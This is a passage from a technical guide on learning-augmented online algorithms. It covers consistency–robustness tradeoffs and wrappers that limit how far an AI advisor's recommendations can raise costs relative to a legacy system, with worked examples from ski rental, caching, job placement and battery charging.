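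If the limit applies to the expected bill, the wrapper can buy early with a small probability. It does best by choosing probabilities that make the expected bill exactly 10% above the legacy bill for every season under 100 days. It then buys early about 17% of the time and, in a long season, saves an average of about 7 out of 199, or 3.6%. For a single purchase of this kind, a strict guarantee relative to the legacy system therefore leaves almost nothing to gain. A vendor who promises both a 10% cap and large savings has either relaxed the cap or changed the problem.

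### How much the price varies

Caching involves a much milder tradeoff than ski rental. Wei and Zhang contrast ski rental with the 2018 caching method of Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, which stays within a constant factor of OPT under perfect predictions and within a factor of order log k under arbitrary ones, for a cache with room for k items. Even a method that uses no advice cannot beat that order. Guard, a later caching method, matches OPT under perfect predictions and has a cap of the same order under arbitrary ones. The likely reason is that a wrong eviction causes only one miss, and the next request for the evicted item exposes the error, so a future in which the advice is wrong soon looks different from one in which it is right.

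The tradeoff in online bidding is unavoidable but favourable. An engineer gives a job a time limit and, if the job fails, restarts it with a larger one. The sum of all the limits is then compared with the time the job needed. Doubling the limit each time keeps this total within 4 times the optimum, and a randomised method lowers the bound to e, about 2.72, on average. Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026), in *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*, add a forecast of the time needed and work out the exact frontier for any cap of 2.885 or more. With a cap of 4, the best consistency (the ratio when the forecast is right) is about 1.20, so an engineer who now doubles the limits could keep the same cap, on average over the random draw, and come within 20% of the optimum when the forecast is right. For caps between 2.72 and 2.885, there is a small gap between the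 best known method and the proven limit, but by the method's formula, raising the cap from 2.72 to just 2.75 lowers the consistency from 2.72 to about 1.68.

The tradeoff is far worse in one-max search, where a seller has a single item to sell. Prices between 1 and 100 arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept one of them and cannot return to a price already refused. Without advice, the best rule is to take the first price of at least 10, which always yields at least a tenth of the highest price. If an advisor forecasts a high of 100, a seller with a consistency of 2 has to hold out for 50, since the price may really climb to 100. If the price instead climbs to just under 50 and then falls to 1, the seller gets 1, and the ratio of the highest price to the seller's is almost 50. On the frontier, consistency times robustness equals the ratio of the highest possible price to the lowest,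 here 100.

A seller who can sell the item in fractions does much better. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) also gives the frontier for this version, known as one-way trading. With a cap of 10, the indivisible sale gains nothing from advice because its best consistency is also 10. The divisible sale has a consistency of about 1.17 at the same cap, and about 1.004 at a cap of 50. Splitting a large commitment into parts, where possible, may improve a deployer's guarantee more than any change to the wrapper.

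There are also problems where partial trust gains nothing. Hsu and Tseng (2025), in *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice*, study a device that decides when to send status updates to an access point. Stale information has a cost, and so does each update, which the device may not know in advance. Let the most expensive update cost ten times as much as the cheapest. A device that ignores the advice has a ratio of about 10.5 to the optimum. Their algorithm is on the frontier when updates are expensive, and its trust parameter works as in ski rental, with a smaller λ for more trust:

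| λ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1/2 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| 1/10 | 10.1 | 100.5 |

Following the advice blindly gives a consistency of 1 but no cap on how badly the device can perform. At intermediate levels of trust, the device loses much of its robustness and gains almost no consistency. Hsu and Tseng conclude that such a device should trust its advisor completely or not at all, which makes the trust parameter useless as a compromise.

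Many published tradeoff curves are only upper bounds, meaning they show what one algorithm achieves, and someone may find a better one. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is true of many results for scheduling and resource allocation, whereas the ski rental frontier is tight for large B. A deployer who dislikes an upper bound can ask for a better wrapper. If the curve is a proven frontier, the only way to improve on it is to change the problem, for instance by splitting the decision, getting information earlier or accepting a guarantee on average.

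### When a small error costs as much as a large one

An algorithm on the frontier can still be brittle. Benomar and Perchet show this with a search along a line. A target lies somewhere to the left or right of the starting point, and the searcher goes back and forth, travelling further each time, until they reach it. The frontier algorithm sets its turning points so that one falls exactly on the forecast position. In one setting, this gives a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 10.

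If the forecast is 1,000 metres to the right and the target is there, the searcher finds it after walking about 2,000 metres. If the target is at 1,001 metres instead, the searcher turns round one metre short of it, searches the left side out to 3,000 metres, and comes back, walking about 10,000 metres in total. An error of 0.1% raises the ratio from 2 to 10.

This can be fixed by aiming past the forecast by a random margin, whose average size the user sets as a fraction of the forecast distance. An average margin of 20% raises the consistency bound from 2 to 2.2. If the forecast then falls 1% short, the bound on the expected ratio is 3.0 instead of 10, and the ratio itself still never exceeds 10. That tradeoff is worth making in almost any real deployment.

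When selling a single item, the seller can avoid brittleness without giving up anything. The 2021 frontier algorithm sets a minimum price based on the forecast. In the example with prices from 1 to 100, a consistency of 2 and a cap of 50, it sets the minimum at 50 when the forecast high is 50. If the price peaks at 49.99, the seller refuses it and may end up with 1. In *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) worked out every minimum price that keeps the seller on the frontier. For a forecast of 50, these prices range from 25 to 50. Their algorithm keeps the same consistency and cap but sets the minimum at about 25.5, so the seller can still accept the true high when it is only slightly more than half the forecast.

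The guarantee still weakens quickly as the forecast error grows. When the forecast is 10% off, it guarantees the seller only 31% of the highest price, compared with 50% when the forecast is perfect. The paper also proves that, at this cap, no frontier algorithm can have a bound of the same form that declines more slowly.

In the divisible sale, or one-way trading, by contrast, every frontier algorithm is brittle. Elenter and colleagues proved this in 2024, and both Benomar papers start from that result. Any error, however small, therefore removes the consistency of 1.004 and leaves the seller with only the cap of 50. To get a guarantee that holds under small errors, the seller has to move off the frontier and accept a worse consistency or a worse cap. Elenter and colleagues propose that the user specify in advance how performance may decline with the error.

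A deployer comparing two wrappers should therefore ask for the guaranteed ratio at the advisor's usual error, say 5%. The wrapper with worse consistency may well have the better ratio at that error.

### A separate guarantee for each forecast

Consistency and robustness are worst cases over all forecasts, but the wrapper sees the forecast before it acts. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) defines both separately for each forecast value. It shows that the ski rental rule of Kumar and colleagues takes unnecessary risks for many forecasts, even though it is on the overall frontier. When the forecast is 60 days, the rule waits until day 200 to buy, with a worst ratio of 2.99. Buying on day 100 would be just as good if the forecast is right, and its worst ratio is 1.99.

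Their own rule does buy on day 100 whenever the forecast is below 100 days. If the forecast is slightly longer, it plans to rent for exactly the forecast season and buys the day after. For long forecasts it buys early, as before. With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the switch to early buying comes at forecasts of 150 days:

| Forecast | Kumar and colleagues: purchase day | Ratio if right / worst ratio | Prediction-specific rule: purchase day | Ratio if right / worst ratio |
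|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 200 | 1 / 2.99 | 100 | 1 / 1.99 |
| 120 days | 50 | 1.49 / 2.98 | 121 | 1.20 / 2.20 |
| 300 days | 50 | 1.49 / 2.98 | 50 | 1.49 / 2.98 |

The rule also suits a deployer who compares it with the legacy system. For forecasts below 100 days, it does the same thing as the break-even rule, so it can't do worse. For forecasts of 100 to 118 days, it buys between day 101 and day 119, which is within the 10% allowance. Forecasts above 118 days require a larger allowance.

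The improvement makes the rule less smooth, meaning that a small forecast error can raise the cost sharply. Suppose the forecast is 120 days and the season lasts 121. The prediction-specific rule buys on the last day and pays 220, while the older rule pays 149. If the season had ended a day earlier, as forecast, the prediction-specific rule would have paid only 120.

Li, Christianson and Li ran 10,000 simulated seasons of up to 1,000 days, and their rule had a lower average ratio than both the older rule and the break-even rule. But the forecasts were either exactly right or had noise with a standard deviation of 500 days, so the test included hardly any near misses, the errors to which the rule is most vulnerable. In a test on real idle times from a smartphone, a randomised version of the rule had the lowest ratios except when forecasts were very good, when blindly trusting them did better.

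For the sale of a single item, one version of the algorithm protects against small forecast errors. The user chooses an error size, and the consistency guarantee must hold whenever the forecast is within that distance of the truth. Suppose again that prices range from 1 to 100 and trust and caution have equal weight, and that the forecast high is 8. Under the plain version, the seller waits for a price of at least 8. For this forecast, its consistency is 1 and its cap is 12.5, but if the high is 7.99, the seller may get only 1. Under the tolerant version, with the error set to 0.5, the seller waits for at least 7.5. The ratio is then at most 1.13 as long as the forecast is within 0.5 of the truth, and the cap is 13.3. This guarantee is easier to use than a smoothness bound because the deployer can compare the chosen error with the advisor's record.

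### What makes a tradeoff harsh

A deployer can often judge how harsh the tradeoff will be before anyone proves a theorem. One warning sign is a decision that cannot be undone, such as buying skis or setting a peak in electricity use. Large consumers often pay for the energy they use plus a charge based on their highest demand in the billing period. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who pays both and has to buy a fixed amount of energy by a deadline. A large purchase at a low price creates a peak charge that the operator cannot lower by buying less later.

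If the operator doesn't know when the deadline will fall, no useful cap is possible. Prices could be low for a while. If the operator has bought more than half the energy by the end of that period, a long run of free energy may follow, which an optimal plan would have used in tiny portions with almost no peak. If the operator has bought less, the next hour may be the last, at the highest price. Whatever the operator does, the worst ratio grows in proportion to the number of hours.

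With a known deadline there is a cap, but requiring near-perfect consistency roughly squares it. If the best cap without advice is of order 10, it becomes of order 100. Bibbens and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this limit up to a constant factor. They also show that averaging the advisor's purchases with those of a cautious rule doesn't work, because the average keeps a fixed share of any peak the advisor creates. On historical prices from four US grid regions, with day-ahead prices as the forecast, their algorithms came within about 20% of the optimum on average, so the worst-case cap reflects price sequences that were not typical there.

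The tradeoff can be even worse when changes of state are penalized. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) considers an operator who receives a recommendation from the advisor and picks a setting in every round. The operator is penalized for the result and for the distance moved from the previous setting. The penalty for a setting need not be convex, so a compromise between two good settings may be terrible. The wrapper therefore has to follow either the advisor or a cautious rule that always moves to the setting with the lowest penalty at the moment.

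The difficulty arises when the advisor moves away from the low-cost setting. The wrapper could reduce its cost by leaving the advisor for that setting, but if the advisor turns out to be right, the wrapper will have incurred the cost of moving there and back. To keep its consistency at 1.5, the wrapper has to wait until the advisor's own cost is about twice that of the round trip. By then the advisor may have moved further away, which raises the cost of the round trip, so the wrapper has to wait again.

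Whether a wrapper can have a finite cap, and how large that cap must be, depends on how quickly costs rise with distance from the lowest-cost setting. Let α be the rise per unit of distance, where moving one unit costs 1. At α = 0.5, a wrapper can have a finite cap with a consistency just above 1.5. At α = 0.2, no deterministic wrapper with a consistency below 1.5 has a finite cap. Where a cap exists, the lowest achievable robustness for a consistency of 1 + ε grows exponentially in 1/(αε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Halving ε therefore roughly squares this cap.

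Convex costs ease the tradeoff because the wrapper can choose a setting between the advisor's and the legacy system's. For a single adjustable quantity, Rutten and colleagues have a method with a consistency of 1.1 and a robustness of 231. Their lower bound on robustness at that consistency is 5, so the best achievable robustness is somewhere between 5 and 231.

*Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice* (Christianson, Handina and Wierman, 2022) extends the convex case to many quantities at once. It proves that a wrapper that only switches between the advisor and a fixed fallback can't have both a consistency below 3 and a finite cap. A wrapper that blends the two can get its consistency close to √2, about 1.41, when distances are measured in a straight line. If the advisor and the fallback never recommend settings more than a distance D apart, blending can achieve a consistency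 of 1 + ε for any ε > 0, with a cap that grows only in proportion to D/ε.

"Milder" is relative here. With D = 1, ε = 0.2 and a total legacy cost of at least 1, the formula guarantees that the wrapper costs at most 1.2 times as much as the advisor and at most about 45 times as much as the legacy system. Nobody has proved that a factor of 45 is necessary, but a deployer relying on this guarantee would have to accept it.

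The remaining warning sign is that the decision comes up only a few times. Christianson and colleagues describe an earlier randomised switching method whose cost is limited to within a factor of 1 + ε of both the advisor's cost and the fallback's guarantee, plus a fixed term of order D/ε. That term can exceed the rest of the limit over a short run, but over a long run it hardly matters and the tradeoff largely disappears.

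Repetition helps in ski rental too, if the 10% allowance applies to the running total over many seasons. A mistaken early purchase costs at most 99 more than the break-even rule. After five seasons of 100 days or more, the legacy bill would be 995, and 10% of that covers one such mistake. The wrapper can therefore buy on the first day of the sixth season if the advisor forecasts a long one. If the forecast is right, the skier pays 100 instead of 199, and the 99 saved covers another mistaken purchase. The same wrapper could do almost nothing when the allowance applied to each season separately. A deployer who faces the decision often should therefore think carefully before requiring a cap on each instance.

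## Build the wrapper by switching between the AI and the legacy system

The simplest wrapper tosses a coin once. With probability p it follows the advisor for the whole run, and otherwise it follows the legacy system. If ADV(x) is the advisor's cost on input x, the wrapper's expected cost is

p · ADV(x) + (1 − p) · LEG(x).

This can be enough when the advisor's loss has a known limit. If the advisor's loss is never more than three times the legacy system's, following the advisor with a probability of 5% keeps the expected loss within a 10% allowance. Without such a limit, no probability above zero caps the expected loss relative to the legacy system's. In the two-item cache described earlier, the advisor that always predicts c next has 10,001 misses over 5,000 rounds of a and b, while LRU has 4. A wrapper that follows this advisor with a probability of 1% has 104 misses on average. With ten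 times as many rounds, it averages about 1,000, while LRU still has 4.

The coin toss commits the wrapper to one system before either has produced any results. A better wrapper keeps a running total of each system's losses and switches to the other system when the total for the one it is following gets too high.

### Follow one system until its bill reaches a limit

The standard setting for such wrappers is the metrical task system. An operator is always in one of several states, and moving between two states has a fixed cost, the distance between them. Each round, the operator learns that round's cost for every state, then stays or moves. Examples include caching, where the state is the contents of the cache, and choosing a site for a computing job.

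Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2020), in *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, use a switching rule that Fiat, Rabani and Ravid devised in the 1990s for a related problem. For an advisor and a legacy system that start in the same state, it works as follows:

1. Simulate both systems and keep a running total of what each would have paid, including its moves.
2. Follow the advisor as long as its total stays within a first limit.
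3. When the next round would take the followed system over the limit, double the limit and move to the other system's current state.
4. Repeat step 3 whenever the followed system reaches the current limit.

Suppose a job can run at either of two sites, East and West, and moving it costs 5. The job starts in East, where the price is always 6 an hour, and the legacy system leaves it there. The advisor moves it to West at once and keeps it there. West costs 2 an hour for two hours and 12 an hour after that. The first limit is 10.

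| Hour | Advisor's total | Legacy total | Limit | Wrapper follows | Wrapper pays | Wrapper's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 10 | advisor | 5 + 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 10 | advisor | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 20 | legacy | 5 + 6 | 20 |
| 4 | 33 | 24 | 40 | advisor | 5 + 12 | 37 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | 80 | legacy | 5 + 6 | 48 |
| 6 | 57 | 36 | 80 | legacy | 6 | 54 |
| 7 | 69 | 42 | 80 | legacy | 6 | 60 |
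| 8 | 81 | 48 | 80 | legacy | 6 | 66 |

After eight hours the wrapper has paid 66, compared with 48 for the legacy system and 81 for the advisor. The wrapper returns to the advisor in hour 4, even though the advisor's total is already the higher of the two, because the rule checks each total against the limit and doesn't compare the totals with each other. But because the limit doubles, after the first limit the system not being followed has always passed half the current limit. The followed system's total is therefore never more than twice the other's.

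### Where the factor of nine comes from

Antoniadis and colleagues prove that this rule's total cost is at most nine times that of the cheaper system, whenever the cheaper system's cost is at least the first limit. Moves account for most of that factor. The proof assumes only that the cost of a move is at most the sum of the two systems' total costs. This is always true if distances are the same in both directions, because the wrapper could retrace the moves of the system it is leaving back to the common starting point, then repeat the moves of the system it is switching to.

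Suppose the wrapper has worked through the limits 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 640, and is returning to the legacy system, which it last left at a total cost of 320. In the worst case, the legacy total has not risen since. Following the advisor has cost up to 640, and following the legacy system up to 320. The wrapper's seven moves may have cost 10, 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 and 960, a total of 1,900. The overall cost can therefore reach 2,860, or 8.9 times the legacy system's 320. Longer runs bring this ratio closer to nine.

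The result is much better when moves cost little. If each move costs 5, the same seven moves cost 35, and the wrapper's total cost is at most 995, about 3.1 times the legacy cost. A deployer who knows the largest possible cost of a move should therefore redo this calculation before rejecting the rule because of the factor of nine.

Even a factor of three far exceeds the loss allowances discussed earlier, since "at most three times the legacy cost" means a δ of 200%. The rule also has no trust parameter, so its factor is the same for both systems. Christianson and colleagues give an adjustable switching rule for convex costs, which brings the factor relative to the advisor close to their lower limit of 3. The closer it gets, the higher the cap on cost relative to the legacy system.

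Caching allows a tighter bound. *Better and Simpler Learning-Augmented Online Caching* (Wei, 2020) describes a wrapper that simulates both eviction rules and, whenever it has to evict something, picks an item that the better-performing rule would no longer be holding. The wrapper's cache therefore moves gradually towards the better rule's cache, without ever being replaced all at once. The wrapper has at most twice as many misses as the better rule, plus a constant. If the legacy system is LRU, the wrapper thus has at most twice LRU's misses, plus that constant, however bad the advisor is. *Robust Learning-Augmented Caching* (Chłędowski, Polak and colleagues, 2021) reports that such switching added little overhead to a good predictor in tests on cache traces.

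The factor of two need not be the same on both sides. Wei cites an older result that a deterministic wrapper for caching can stay within C₁ times the advisor's misses and C₂ times the legacy system's, apart from constants, if and only if

1/C₁ + 1/C₂ ≤ 1.

A loss allowance of 10% sets C₂ to 1.1, so C₁ must be at least 11. An allowance of 50% lowers that minimum to 3. These are the same pairs as in the ski rental table, though here the wrapper is compared with the two systems instead of OPT. A deterministic wrapper with a strict cap relative to LRU can therefore guarantee very little of the advisor's benefit, even in a problem where a single mistake does little harm.

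### When the advice is slightly wrong

The bounds so far compare the wrapper with the advisor, however good or bad the advisor is. To get a smoothness guarantee, the deployer also needs to know how the advisor's cost depends on its error. A recommended state can be close to the best one and still have a very high cost, for instance if it puts a machine setting one step outside the safe range.

Antoniadis and colleagues therefore let the operator deviate from the recommendation. In each round, the operator chooses the state with the lowest sum of its current cost and twice its distance from the recommended state, and so leaves the recommended state only when this saves at least as much as the trip there and back costs. If η is the total distance between the recommended states and those of an offline solution with cost OFF, this rule costs at most OFF + 4η. Suppose OFF is 1,000 and the advisor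 recommends the wrong site for ten hours, with a distance of 5 between the sites. Then η is 50 and the rule costs at most 1,200.

This bound has no cap, because η can grow for as long as the run lasts. The bound in *Compressing Value Predictions for Learning-Augmented Metrical Task Systems* (Li, Li and He, 2026) has no cap either. There, the advisor forecasts the future cost of being in a few representative states, and the method estimates the cost of the other states from their distance to these. A deployer can cap either bound by treating the whole method as the advisor and adding a switching wrapper.

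### Switch at random, in small steps

*On-Line Learning and the Metrical Task System Problem* (Blum and Burch, 2000) replaces the sudden changes with gradually shifting probabilities. The wrapper starts with equal probabilities for the two systems. After each round, it lowers each system's weight according to the loss that system would have incurred, so probability gradually shifts toward the system with lower losses.

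The wrapper switches systems only as often as the change in probabilities requires. If the legacy system's probability rises from 50% to 52%, a wrapper that is following the advisor switches with probability 0.02/0.50, or 4%, and one already following the legacy system stays. The expected cost of moving in that hour is then only 2% of the cost of a move. Drawing a system afresh every hour would cause far too many moves, because at equal probabilities the job would change sites about every second hour.

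If D is the largest possible cost of a move, the expected cost is at most

(1 + ε) · min{ADV(x), LEG(x)} + a term of order D/ε.

The deployer chooses ε. A small ε makes the probabilities change slowly, so the wrapper switches less often but takes longer to abandon a bad system. The additive term in the bound accounts for that delay.

In the site example, D is 5 and the legacy system, which is the cheaper of the two, costs 6 an hour. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor in the additive term. If that factor is 1, the term is 50 for ε = 0.1 and 500 for ε = 0.01.

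| Length of run | Cheaper system's cost | Bound with ε = 0.1 | Bound with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 60 | 116 (1.93 times) | 561 (9.34 times) |
| 100 hours | 600 | 710 (1.18 times) | 1,106 (1.84 times) |
| 1,000 hours | 6,000 | 6,650 (1.11 times) | 6,560 (1.09 times) |
| 10,000 hours | 60,000 | 66,050 (1.10 times) | 61,100 (1.02 times) |

The additive term falls below 1% of the cheaper system's cost after about five weeks with ε = 0.1, and after nearly a year with ε = 0.01. If the advisor halves the cost, both times double, because the cost then accumulates half as fast.

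A deployer with a loss allowance of 10% could set ε to 0.05, which makes the additive term 100. The wrapper is then within the allowance, on average over its random draws, once the legacy total reaches 2,000, which takes 333 hours, or about two weeks. The guarantee relative to the advisor is equally tight. The wait is shorter in a busy cache, where Wei gives the additive term as of order k/ε, or about 1,000 misses for 100 items and ε = 0.1. At 1,000 misses a minute, that term falls below 1% of the cache's total misses in under two hours.

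If the legacy rule has no finite competitive ratio, the deployer can add a third system, a textbook algorithm with a proven one. This caps the wrapper's cost relative to OPT, because the wrapper is then also within a factor of 1 + ε of the textbook algorithm, apart from the additive term. Adding the third system makes the additive term about 1.6 times as large and, in the deterministic rule, raises the factor from 9 to 14.5. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (Daniely and Mansour, 2019) proves more generally that one algorithm for a metrical task system can have both the best known competitive ratio and a bound on regret, which is its excess cost over a comparison strategy.

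### Why this doesn't contradict the lower bounds

A wrapper can stay within 5% of both systems, plus an additive term, without contradicting the ski rental proof, which showed that doing better under a good forecast means doing worse under a bad one. The additive term covers the cost of mistakes. When a job is at the wrong site, the wrapper can move it back at a cost of 5, and a few such moves add little to the total over a year of hourly decisions.

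Buying skis costs 100 and can't be reversed. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the additive term is 1,000, while the legacy break-even rule never costs more than 199. The bound still holds, but it allows a bill five times that much.

Short runs of reversible decisions have the same problem. If the advisor would have paid only 10 in the site example, the bound with ε = 0.1 is 61, about six times as much.

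The deployer should therefore compare D/ε with the legacy system's total cost over the period that the guarantee has to cover. D/ε is negligible over a year of cache evictions. But for a single construction contract, or one billing period with a peak charge, switching gives almost no protection because the wrapper can switch only after the money is spent.

### The cost of the system that isn't in use

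Both combiners depend on knowing how well the unused system would have done. This is easy in caching because the requests don't depend on what the cache holds, so the wrapper can list the items each system would be storing and count each system's misses. In the site example, the wrapper needs both sites' prices every hour, even though the job runs at only one. The figures also have to arrive in time. Zhao and colleagues point out that an outcome revealed late can support later analysis but can't guide a controller that has to act now. In the server hall discussed earlier, the deployer needs a model of the building to calculate what the bill would have been under the unused system, so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

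Even where simulation is possible, running a large model every round just to track its performance can take a lot of compute. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (Coşa and Eliáš, 2025) studies a wrapper that may consult only one system per round. The wrapper still receives the whole input, such as every request to the cache, but it gets only the state that the consulted system would be in.

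One such answer isn't enough to calculate a cost. If the answer is that the advisor's cache would now contain items a and b, the advisor may or may not have just loaded one of them. Calculating the cost also requires the previous contents, so the wrapper must consult the same system at least twice in a row. The advisor could report its own cost, but Coşa and Eliáš avoid this because the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of those reports.

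The wrapper follows one system most of the time and occasionally tests a randomly chosen one for a few rounds. During a test, it doesn't act on the tested system's recommendations, but starts from the last known state of the system it was following and makes the lowest-cost move available. The tests are timed randomly because, if they ran in fixed blocks, a system could incur all its costs at the boundaries between blocks, where the wrapper would miss them.

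The expected excess over the better system grows in proportion to the two-thirds power of that system's cost. With full information it grows only with the square root. Leaving out constant factors, the difference is large:

| Better system's cost | Excess when both bills are visible | Excess when only one system can be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 (3.2%) | 100 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 464 (4.6%) |
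| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (1%) |

The wrapper that sees only one system needs a run a hundred times as expensive to bring the excess down to 1%. Coşa and Eliáš also prove that no other method can do substantially better, so the difference is due to the missing information. The bound on the excess rises further if a system needs several rounds to warm up before it gives a usable answer. With eight times as many rounds per test, the bound is four times as large.

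If the advisor is excellent until June and poor afterwards, the better system over the whole year can be a weak benchmark. The same paper therefore compares the wrapper with the best plan, chosen in hindsight, that may change systems k times. The bound on the excess grows roughly with the cube root of k, so allowing eight changes instead of one about doubles it. These guarantees assume that the input and both systems' recommendations don't depend on the wrapper's random draws, so they don't cover an attacker who watches the wrapper's choices and adapts the advice to them.

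### Toss a coin at every step

A wrapper can switch between the two systems without calculating how well either would have done on its own. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general construction for this called "drop or trust blindly". In every round, the advisor recommends an action for the situation the wrapper is actually in. The wrapper takes it with probability 1 − λ and otherwise lets a randomised legacy algorithm decide. (The paper's own parameter instead increases with trust.)

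This works where the single toss fails because the advisor can't control a whole run and the wrapper accepts only actions that the legacy algorithm might have chosen itself. For caching, Dallot and colleagues use random marking, which evicts a random item among those not requested in the current phase. The advisor may choose only among these items, so it can't evict a recently used one. LRU would not work as the legacy algorithm because it has only one possible choice in each situation, so the wrapper would never accept different advice.

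Without advice, the analysis gives this wrapper a ratio of about 10.4 for a cache of 100 items. With advice, the guarantees are as follows:

| λ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 8 | 13.8 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 20.7 |
| 1/4 | 2.7 | 41.5 |
| 1/10 | 2.2 | 100 |

These figures are much weaker than those of the randomised combiner. With ε = 0.1 and a suitable fallback, Wei's version has a consistency of 1.1 and a robustness of about 5.7, plus the additive term. Tossing a coin at every step is therefore mainly interesting when the deployer can't simulate the unused system or doesn't want to spend resources on doing so.

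In online matching, fully trusting the advice can be surprisingly safe. For example, visitors to a website arrive one at a time, each can see one of several adverts, and each advert runs once. Without advice, the legacy algorithm makes at least 63% as many matches as the optimum, on average. At λ = 1/2, the guarantee is 79% with perfect advice and 50% with the worst. Lowering λ towards 0 brings the first figure close to 100%. The second stays at 50% for any λ below about 0.69, so in that range these two measures give no reason to hold back any trust.

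The framework models advice between perfect and worthless by assuming that each recommendation is bad with some probability β, independently of the others. A bad recommendation can be as harmful as possible. The independence assumption is optimistic for an advisor that has gone out of date, since its errors will tend to cluster.

Dallot and colleagues partly make up for this by proving their bounds for every stretch of the run, starting from whatever state the wrapper is in. They call this anytime competitiveness. It compares the wrapper with the best possible continuation, whereas the condition of the same name for cooling systems limits the running total relative to the legacy system. A separate monitor can therefore track the advisor's accuracy and change λ mid-run, and the guarantee for the new setting applies from then on. Like the combiners, the method needs many decisions. Dallot and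 colleagues warn that this kind of analysis gives deceptively simple guarantees for one-shot problems such as ski rental.

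## Build the wrapper by limiting how far the AI departs from the legacy action

A switching wrapper follows either the AI or the legacy system. When the action is a quantity, such as a charging rate or a temperature setting, a wrapper can also choose a value between the two. In every round, it calculates what the legacy system would do and which actions would still let it stay within the guaranteed cost limit. These actions form the safe set. The wrapper then takes the action in this set closest to the AI's proposal, a step called projection. If the proposal is already in the set, the wrapper uses it unchanged.

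Li and colleagues prove their cap of 1 + δ times the legacy cost with this method, which they call Robustness-Constrained Learning (RCL). The cap has no additive term, and its proof doesn't depend on how the legacy system picks its actions.

### Keep enough in reserve to go back

Suppose an operator sets a battery's charging rate once an hour and learns each hour's ideal rate just before deciding. The hour's cost is the squared distance from the ideal rate, plus half the squared change from the previous hour's rate. The legacy system stays at 50, and the wrapper starts there too. The loss allowance δ is 21%, which keeps the numbers simple.

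Checking after every hour that the wrapper's total cost is within 1.21 times the legacy total doesn't guarantee that the wrapper can stay within that limit in later hours. Suppose the ideal rate in the first hour is 60. The legacy system incurs a cost of 100, so the limit is 121. The AI proposes 64, which has a cost of 16 + 98 = 114 and passes the check. If the ideal rate then drops to 50, the legacy system incurs no further cost and the limit stays at 121. Going back to 50 would add 98 to the wrapper's total. Even the rate with the lowest cost, about 54.7, would add 65 and bring the total to 179, so no action in the second hour can keep the wrapper within the limit.

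RCL therefore sets money aside for the way back. If g is the gap between the wrapper's action and the legacy action, the wrapper may only take actions for which

wrapper's total + reserve ≤ (1 + δ) · legacy total,

where, for this kind of moving cost,

reserve = (1 + 1/(√(1 + δ) − 1)) · g².

With δ = 0.21, the reserve is 11 · g². The proposal of 64 would need a reserve of 2,156, so it is far outside the safe set.

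The reserve works because the wrapper can always return to the legacy action in the next round. Let a be the legacy system's own move in that round. The wrapper has to cover at most a + g, and

½(a + g)² ≤ (1 + δ) · ½a² + ½(1 + 1/δ) · g².

The allowance already permits the first term on the right, and the reserve covers the second, which is the extra cost of returning. After the return the gap is zero, so the wrapper needs no reserve. Li and colleagues repeat this argument for each round to show that the legacy action is always in the safe set.

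In this example, the return exceeds the permitted amount by at most 2.9 · g², so a reserve of 11 · g² is nearly four times what the cap requires. With a reserve of 2.9 · g², the wrapper could move to 55.4 in the first hour instead of 52.3. Li and colleagues chose the size of their reserve to tighten a second bound, which compares the wrapper with the AI, and they suggest studying other reserves. A deployer who mainly needs the cap could benefit a lot from a smaller one.

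If information about the ideal rate arrives late, the wrapper needs a second reserve for each hour whose cost hasn't arrived yet. Here that reserve is another 11 · g². The legacy system's costs also don't count towards the limit until they arrive. With a delay of one hour, the wrapper would have to copy the legacy system in the first hour.

### Earning slack and spending it

In the next table the AI proposes 60 every hour. This is right for four hours and wrong afterwards.

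| Hour | Ideal rate | Wrapper's rate | Wrapper's total | Legacy total | Limit | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52.3 | 62 | 100 | 121 | 59 |
| 2 | 60 | 53.5 | 104 | 200 | 242 | 138 |
| 3 | 60 | 54.6 | 134 | 300 | 363 | 229 |
| 4 | 60 | 55.5 | 155 | 400 | 484 | 329 |
| 5 | 50 | 55.2 | 183 | 400 | 484 | 301 |
| 6 | 50 | 55.0 | 208 | 400 | 484 | 276 |

During the first four hours, the wrapper gains slack because the limit rises by 121 an hour and the wrapper pays less than the legacy system, so it can allow a larger gap each hour. By the end of hour 4 it has saved 245, although the AI alone would have paid only 50 in total.

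From hour 5 the wrapper uses that slack to follow bad advice. It closes only about 4% of the gap each hour, because it always takes the permitted action closest to the AI's proposal. After 16 hours of bad advice, its total passes the legacy system's 400. If the AI's advice never changes, the total approaches 484 without exceeding it. The projection doesn't account for the AI's recent record, so a persistently bad advisor will use up the whole allowance.

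The second bound is very loose in this example. It limits the wrapper's cost over the first four hours to 1,735, far above both the cap of 484 and the actual cost of 155. The theorem's guarantee that the wrapper can follow the AI exactly applies only if the AI stays very close to the legacy action or the legacy system's costs are high. With a legacy cost of 100 an hour, the AI must stay within 0.6 of the legacy rate.

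*Learning-Augmented Decentralized Online Convex Optimization in Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several controllers that share some costs, such as data centres in different regions. Each controller learns its neighbours' actions one step late, so it counts a share of the joint cost as its own and keeps a reserve to cover what the neighbours might be doing. If every controller meets its own cost bound, the network's total cost is at most 1 + δ times the legacy total.

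### Train the model with the limit in place

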